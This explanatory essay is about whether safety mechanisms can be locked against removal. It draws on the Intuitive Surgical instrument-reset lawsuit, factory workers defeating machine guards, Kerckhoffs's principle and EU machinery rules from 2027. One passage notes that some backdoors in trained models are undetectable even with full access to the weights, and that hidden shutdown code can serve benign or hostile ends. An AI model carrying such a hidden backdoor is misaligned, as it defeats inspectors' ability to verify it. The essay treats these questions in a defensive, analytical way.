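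That doesn't make the eleventh use safe. An FDA official told Rebotix in April 2022 that the agency reviews test data only up to the number of uses on the label, so an instrument with a new chip and more uses needs a new review. He later added that this was an informal view. Six months without harm is also weak evidence about rare faults. Suppose SIS had serviced 300 instruments, an invented figure, and one reset instrument in 1,000 had a fault that would injure somebody. The chance of seeing no injury would be 0.999 to the power of 300, or about 74 per cent.

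### What stopped the hospitals

The robot accepted the reset instruments, but Intuitive could tell from its own systems that the instruments had passed their limit. The company warned the hospitals in writing that they were breaking their contracts and that it might stop servicing their robots. A new da Vinci costs more than 2 million dollars, according to SIS's complaint, and a trial witness said that without Intuitive's support it was good only as a paperweight. All of SIS's customers stopped using its service.

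The hospitals' choice is easy to understand. Suppose a hospital performs 500 operations a year, using four instruments in each. Resetting every instrument once would save it 54 dollars per use, or 108,000 dollars a year, but would risk its whole robotic surgery programme.

So the chip did not prevent resets, but Intuitive could detect and punish them. It had this power because hospitals kept coming back to it for maintenance. The designer of the crate-lifting robot would have much less power over a factory that already had the drawings and no longer needed her.

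### The trial and the appeal

Restore and Rebotix sued Intuitive in 2019 and 2020, and both settled shortly before trial. SIS sued in May 2021. Its main claim was *tying*, where a firm that dominates the market for one product uses that power to make customers buy a second product from it. SIS's expert put Intuitive's share of the American market for this type of surgical robot at over 99 per cent.

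The trial began on 6 January 2025 and lasted three weeks, but it ended over how to define the market. American courts judge restrictions on a single brand's parts and repairs by a special test from a 1992 case about Kodak photocopiers. Kodak had plenty of competitors, so a customer who disliked its repair policy could have bought another copier. To win such a case, a repair firm has to show why competition between brands failed to protect customers, for instance because they didn't know about the restriction when they bought the machine or couldn't work out its lifetime cost. The firm also has to show that switching to another brand is expensive.

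After changing her mind more than once, Martínez-Olguín ruled that the jury would have to apply this test. SIS had presented no evidence on it, so it accepted judgment for Intuitive and appealed, and the jury never gave a verdict. The judgment rested on SIS's failure to prove a market, and the judge had kept most of the evidence about the FDA's process from the jury. Intuitive (2025) therefore read the judgment generously when it said that it recognised the central role of the company's commitment to patient safety.

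The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, took an interest because of its work on the right to repair. In its *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2025), filed on 6 August in support of neither party, the FTC called the jury instruction a critical legal error, because competition between robots can't restrain the price of instruments if there is hardly any such competition. The FTC took no position on whether Intuitive had broken the law.

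The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed the judgment on 13 August 2026. Koh, writing for three judges, decided three points:

- SIS did not have to pass the photocopier test, because it had presented evidence that Intuitive dominated the market for the robots themselves.
- Intuitive had waived its argument that SIS failed to prove this dominance before 2019, and the evidence was sufficient anyway.
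- A reasonable jury could find that Intuitive's process for approving outside repairs was illusory.

The last point matters because Intuitive's contracts allow instruments the company has approved. Intuitive says it approved dozens of outside products and services and never rejected an application for a modified instrument, and that SIS never applied. SIS replied that the early approvals were for things like detergents and instrument trays. Intuitive's president had testified that before November 2022 the company had no established process for approving repaired instruments.

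The court sent the case back without deciding whether Intuitive broke the law. It also expressed no view on whether the controls serve patient safety or on the decision to limit the FDA evidence, because neither side had appealed those points. A separate case by hospitals is also open. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Class Certification* (2025) lets them sue as a group. That group could include thousands of buyers, according to Law360 (2025).

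### Locks and competition law

A designer who makes a safety mechanism hard to remove may therefore have to defend it in court against a repair firm. Both sides in the SIS case accepted a three-step legal test. The challenger first has to show that a restriction harms customers by weakening competition. The designer can then answer that the restriction has a genuine benefit, and the challenger can reply that something less restrictive would have achieved it. In 2024, Judge Martínez-Olguín left the patient safety argument to a jury because the evidence conflicted.

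Suppose the designer of the lifting robot sold nearly every such robot in the United States, and locked the motor chip so that it worked only with her safety controller. A repair firm could claim that she added the lock to sell controllers. She could answer with tests showing that other controllers stopped the arm too late. Her defense would be weaker if her sales department had proposed the lock and her engineers had looked for a safety reason afterwards, since a court may read her early business plans.

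She could also agree to pair the motor chip with any controller that passed a published stopping test. This would make the lock easier to defend in court, but it might weaken the lock, because more firms would need access to the pairing process and one of them could leak it. A designer with many competitors faces less legal risk in the United States, where a challenger would have to pass the photocopier test, but other countries have their own rules.

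The case weakens the idea that a designer can guarantee a safety limit by engineering alone, because a court could order the designer to open even a lock that nobody else can break. It does not mean that safety locks are illegal. SIS objected mainly to the contracts and the letters, and no court has yet ruled that the counter itself broke the law.

### Defeated guards in factories

Unlike the hospitals, which wanted to save money on instruments, factory workers who defeat a guard usually want to get on with the job. The best-known figures come from a survey published in 2006 by the federation of German accident insurers, then called the HVBG. The federation estimated that people had defeated about 37 per cent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or temporarily, and attributed about a quarter of accidents at machines to defeated devices.

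Common reasons for bypassing a guard were that it slowed the work down or got in the way when somebody had to set up the machine, clear a fault or watch the tool cutting. Some of these ordinary tasks are nearly impossible if the machine runs only with its door closed. Workers can bypass a guard without being opposed to safety, just as drivers can when they remove a speed limiter.

The 37 per cent figure is a rough estimate. It came from questionnaires, and people may understate a practice that could get them or their employer into trouble, or overstate it because bad cases are easier to remember. It covers metalworking, where operators have to open guards often, so it may not apply to a warehouse. Safety firms still quote it twenty years later, although machines have changed a lot since.

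Under ISO 14119, ISO's standard on interlocks, designers should address people's motives for bypassing an interlock before they turn to the lock itself. The designer uses a table in the standard to check, for each task, such as setting up, changing a tool or clearing a jam, whether somebody can do it with the protective device working and whether it would be quicker or easier without. If there is an incentive to bypass the device, she should try to change the machine. For example, she might add a set-up mode in which the machine moves slowly with the guard open, and only while the operator holds down a switch.

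If people still have a reason to defeat the interlock, the designer has to make it harder to do. She can put the switch out of reach, shield it or hide it, fasten it with rivets or non-removable screws, and use a coded part that is hard to imitate. The controller can also check that the signals make sense. If a machine needs loading every ten minutes and its switch has shown the door shut all morning, somebody has probably taped down the switch.

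The technician unscrewed the lifting robot's scanner because the robot stopped forty times a shift. If each stop lasts 45 seconds, the stops take up half an hour a shift. With stronger screws, he would still save that half hour by removing the scanner. The designer could instead make the arm slow down when somebody is 3 metres away, so that most people have passed before it has to stop. If this cuts the stops to ten a shift, they take up seven and a half minutes, and he may leave the scanner in place.

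The same reasoning suggests that hospitals would have had less reason to look for a reset if Intuitive had raised the limit on its surgical instruments, where tests supported it, or lowered their price. But Intuitive earned money from the limit, so either change would have reduced its revenue. A designer who earns nothing from a safety mechanism doesn't have this conflict.

### Bypasses that leave no record

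Court records and surveys are good evidence that people defeat protective mechanisms for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or time, but much worse evidence of how often they do. Intuitive wrote to nearly every hospital where it discovered reset instruments, so hospitals whose reset instruments it never discovered are missing from the court record. The record also lacks a jury's comparison of the safety evidence, because two earlier cases settled and the SIS trial ended before its jury could make one.

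Surveys count only the bypasses that somebody has noticed and is willing to mention. Suppose a factory has 50 machines with a missing guard and 50 with a wrongly set safety distance. If its safety officer notices 80 per cent of the missing guards and 20 per cent of the wrong settings, she reports 40 missing guards and 10 wrong settings, which makes missing guards look four times as common.

An omission can be even harder to count. A firm that builds a machine from old plans or software, as at least one 3D printer maker may have done, might not know that a later version had a safety check. It couldn't then report the omission in a survey, and nobody would sue it for defeating a mechanism that its machines never had.

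## Secrecy and intricacy as grounds for trust

A factory that unknowingly leaves out a safety mechanism can't tell the warehouse owner who buys the robot. Even if the mechanism is there and works, she needs a reason to believe so. The designer might tell her that no builder could have found it because it is hidden, or that no builder could have removed it because it is intertwined with the rest of the robot. Cryptographers have argued about whether to rely on secrecy since the nineteenth century.

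### Kerckhoffs's rule for military ciphers

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught in Paris, published *La cryptographie militaire* in a French military journal. The article lists six requirements for a cipher that an army can use in the field. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "the system" he meant the code books, tables and machines that many officers had to carry. The key would stay secret, and the officers had to be able to memorise it and change it at will.

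He argued that a secret system held by too many people was unsafe even if none of them took bribes, because any battle that one of them fought in could expose it. An army could therefore safely give such a system only to its commanders in chief. He rejected one recent cipher for use in war, although it seemed unbreakable, because it absolutely had to stay secret. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked.

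Kerckhoffs also tells a story about misplaced confidence. During a war between Russia and Turkey, a coded dispatch reached the French war ministry on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and the officer solved the message in a few hours. The ministry had been relying on this cipher and found out by accident how weak it was. (The officer was the minister's son, so the secret was safe.)

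A robot's drawings are hard to keep secret because factories, suppliers and repair shops all need copies. If a safety mechanism is secure only while nobody understands the drawings, one leak exposes every robot of that design. If its security depends on a secret key instead, the designer can replace the key after a leak.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, applied the same idea to computers and called it *open design*. They wanted protection to depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a whole design. Reviewers can then study the design without weakening it, and sceptical users can satisfy themselves that it is good enough for their purposes. The warehouse owner is one such user. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

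### How long secrecy delays a builder

A designer can accept both principles and still keep her drawings private. If the mechanism would still hold once everyone knew about it, secrecy does little harm and makes some extra work for every builder. That may be enough to stop a technician with little time and only basic tools, and it may give the designer time to notice an attempt and respond. This is the best argument for secrecy, and I think it is correct but limited.

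Its weakness is that the delay rarely lasts.

Kerckhoffs rejected a similar argument for weak ciphers. Some authorities held that a cipher was good enough if it took three or four hours to break, because wartime orders need to stay secret only that long. He replied that some messages matter for much longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that an enemy who has solved one message can read every later message in the same key at once. Similarly, a builder who has found a hidden mechanism doesn't have to find it again, though Kerckhoffs was discussing the strength of ciphers rather than the secrecy of designs.

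As an invented example, say that it costs 2 million euros to study a robot and work out how to build it without its hidden mechanism, and that leaving the mechanism out saves 250 euros a unit. For a factory that makes 10,000 units, the study adds

2,000,000 / 10,000 = 200 euros

to the cost of each, so the factory still gains. A cloner who makes 1,000 units couldn't recover the cost of the study himself, but if the factory shares its result, he pays nothing and saves the full 250 euros.

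The factory may prefer to keep the result secret, since rivals who paid nothing for it could undercut its prices. But its engineers may change jobs, or it may decide to sell the method. A rival could also buy one of its robots and compare it with an original to see which parts were left out. If the study takes a year and the robot stays in production for ten, the designer may get only a year or two of protection.

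If builders find the mechanism, the designer can hide it somewhere else in the next model, which makes sense if moving it takes her less work than finding it again takes them. The robots she has already sold would still have it in the old place. She can also give every robot a different secret, so that what a builder learns from one doesn't help him with the next. This protects much better, but such a secret is really a key, and she could then publish the rest of the design.

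### Testing for a function that nobody will describe

The designer of the crate-lifting robot might claim that it has a second, secret mechanism that stops the arm if the scanner fails, but refuse to explain how to test it. If the owner walks towards the arm and it stops, she learns nothing about the secret mechanism, because the scanner would have stopped the arm anyway. If she was 70 per cent confident beforehand that the mechanism was there, and the robot is equally likely to pass this test with or without it, she should still be 70 per cent confident.

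If the designer tells her how to disconnect the scanner safely and what the robot should then do, the test becomes useful. Say that a robot with the second mechanism passes 99 per cent of the time, and one without it passes 5 per cent of the time. After a pass, the probability that the mechanism is there is

(0.7 × 0.99) / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.05) ≈ 0.98

Like the owner, the factory can't tell when the secret mechanism is missing. Its final test covers only the functions that the designer listed, so a unit without the mechanism passes. If the purchasing department replaces a chip that has no obvious purpose with a cheaper one, the change may go unnoticed. Hiding a mechanism to prevent deliberate removal can therefore make builders more likely to leave it out by accident.

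An inspector may also find a hidden function and not know what it is for. For example, a robot's program might cut the motors when it receives a signed radio message. This could be an emergency stop, but it could also let the designer shut down the robots of a customer who is late with a payment, or let a thief who has stolen the signing key halt every warehouse in a city. The code could be the same in all three cases, so the inspector couldn't determine its purpose by reading it. In the da Vinci dispute, both sides knew what the counter did and still disagreed about whether it was a safety mechanism.

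A cautious inspector would treat all undocumented functions as hostile and want them removed, including those that protect people. If she allowed secret functions because some are benign, anyone who planted a harmful one could claim that it was benign too. She also can't rely on finding them all, since some backdoors in trained models are undetectable even to someone with all the weights.

European Union law makes it hard to keep a machine's safety functions secret from its users. It requires manufacturers to design machines so that users can test the safety functions, where applicable, and to describe any special test procedures needed.

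### Telling an inspector but not the builder

A designer could describe the mechanism only to a trusted inspector. European law already provides for something like this. The manufacturer must keep a technical file that describes the machine, its hazards and the protective measures against them. A national authority can also request the source code or programming logic of the safety software, giving its reasons, if it needs them to check compliance. The authorities must keep trade secrets confidential unless disclosure is in the public interest.

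An inspector who knows what to look for can check finished robots as well as drawings. If a factory leaves the mechanism out of 5 per cent of its units and she examines 60 chosen at random, her chance of finding at least one bad unit is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

If the factory leaves it out of only 1 per cent, her chance falls to about 45 per cent. She should pick the units herself and buy some in shops, because the factory could prepare good ones for her.

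But every inspector who learns the secret could leak it, which is Kerckhoffs's objection again. If each of 20 inspectors had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in any year (an invented figure), the chance of a leak within ten years would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. The owner also has to take the inspector's word for the result, and one inspector may miss a fault that more reviewers would have found.

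The law lets the manufacturers of many machines declare on their own responsibility that a machine complies, so no outside inspector checks it before sale. Stricter procedures apply to some products, including safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This wording may not cover a model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

The designer can often avoid the problem by publishing the mechanism and its test and keeping only the signing key secret. If the controller is supposed to run only software that she has signed, she can give the owner a harmless unsigned program to load. If the robot does not start, the owner knows that the check works and has learned nothing about the key. Publication tells a builder what he has to defeat, but he would have found that out anyway the first time he loaded his own software.

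### Designs too tangled to alter

A design can be intricate without being secret. The designer could publish everything and rely on builders being unable to change one part without spoiling another. But she might then be unable to change the design herself, or even check it.

Alongside open design, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended *economy of mechanism*, keeping the protective parts of a system as small and simple as possible. Most mistakes in a program show up in use because something doesn't work, but a mistake that lets people bypass a protection may go unnoticed because honest users never try to bypass it. Somebody has to search for it line by line, which is practical only if the design is small.

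Clarke expected robots' values to be scattered, so that nobody could simply take out one module and put in another. He raised this as a problem, though it may appeal to a designer who wants safety mechanisms that builders can't leave out. He imagined a future culture that cared about things people in the late twentieth century had neglected. If it inherited robots with the older values built in, it might struggle to change them. He concluded that machines with values need some way to adapt, or at least a way for people to impose changes.

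Ordinary faults would cause the same trouble much sooner. When the lifting robot gets slower brakes, its minimum distance has to rise from 1.3 metres to 2.1. In a simple design, that means changing one number. In a tangled one, the old distance might affect 40 separate pieces of the program, each for a different situation. If the designer has a 98 per cent chance of finding any one of them, her chance of finding them all is

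0.98^40 ≈ 0.45

The designer of an intricate safety mechanism will probably leave at least one situation in which the robot's arm stops too late. A builder who wants to disable the mechanism can be less thorough. If he misses one piece, the robot still stops for people in one situation out of 40, and he may not mind. Intricacy can therefore be a bigger obstacle to the designer than to the builder.

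A designer has an advantage if she keeps a clean version of the program and gives builders a scrambled copy, because she can check and correct the clean version, then scramble it again. But this protection is a form of obscurity, since it depends on keeping the clean version private. An inspector who sees only the scrambled copy has to trust that the two match. A trained model usually has no clean version for its designer to check.

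The European Union requires that machines with self-evolving behaviour can be corrected at all times to keep them safe. It also requires manufacturers to prevent operators from changing settings in ways that could be dangerous. A key can meet both requirements because it lets only some people make changes, whereas an intricate design makes changes harder for everyone, including those who need to correct the machine.

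### What European law requires from 2027

The machinery regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has a section on "protection against corruption". It sets four main requirements:

- Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical to meeting the safety requirements, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption.
- They must give similar protection to hardware that transmits signals or data for connecting to that software.
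- The machine must identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, and make this information easily accessible at all times.
- The evidence of intervention that it collects must cover its configuration and the relevant hardware as well as its software.

Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the circumstances and risks call for it. None of this requires manufacturers to make alteration impossible.

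The technician who changes the lifting robot's minimum distance from 1.3 metres to 0.2 should therefore leave a trace, but the warehouse owner may not be able to see it. The five-year log exists only for manufacturers to demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks, and buyers have no right under the rule to read it. The owner can look up which software the robot reports, but an altered program could report the old version number. A separate chip that measured the software and signed the result would be better evidence of what the robot is running.

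The regulation doesn't cover machines designed for military or police use, or research machines for temporary use in laboratories. Machines lawfully placed on the market under the earlier rules can stay on sale. The rules for trained models are still changing. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a 2026 amendment exempts machinery from the EU AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems. The European Commission must add those obligations to the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards adopted under the AI Act, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

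### Detecting altered robots or preventing alteration

Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a summary of Saltzer and Schroeder's work, says that they thought recording unblocked attacks, an idea they knew from physical security, applied imperfectly to computers. A burglar who forces a filing cabinet leaves a broken lock, but a technician who alters a robot's program may also be able to erase the record of the change. The robot's designer can reduce this risk by sending copies of the record to a computer that the technician can't reach.

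Detection and prevention work best together, as another invented example shows. In a large fleet of robots, people try to disable the safety mechanism 20 times a year, and each robot has ten years of use left. A lock stops 95 per cent of the attempts. An annual inspection finds 90 per cent of the altered robots, and the inspector has them repaired. An altered robot then runs without the mechanism for about 0.6 years on average, which is half a year until the next inspection plus a little because the inspector misses some.

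| Protection | Robots altered each year | Average time altered | Total robot-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 years | 200 |
| Inspection only | 20 | 0.6 years | 12 |
| Lock only | 1 | 10 years | 10 |
| Both | 1 | 0.6 years | 0.6 |

Inspection does not help someone injured by an altered robot on its first day, so prevention matters most where a single failure could kill. But if there is a lock and no inspection, the owner cannot tell which robot has been altered.

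Secrecy may strengthen the lock for a while by giving the builder more to work out. But it weakens the inspection from the start, because an inspector can't recognise an altered robot unless she knows what an unaltered one should contain and do.
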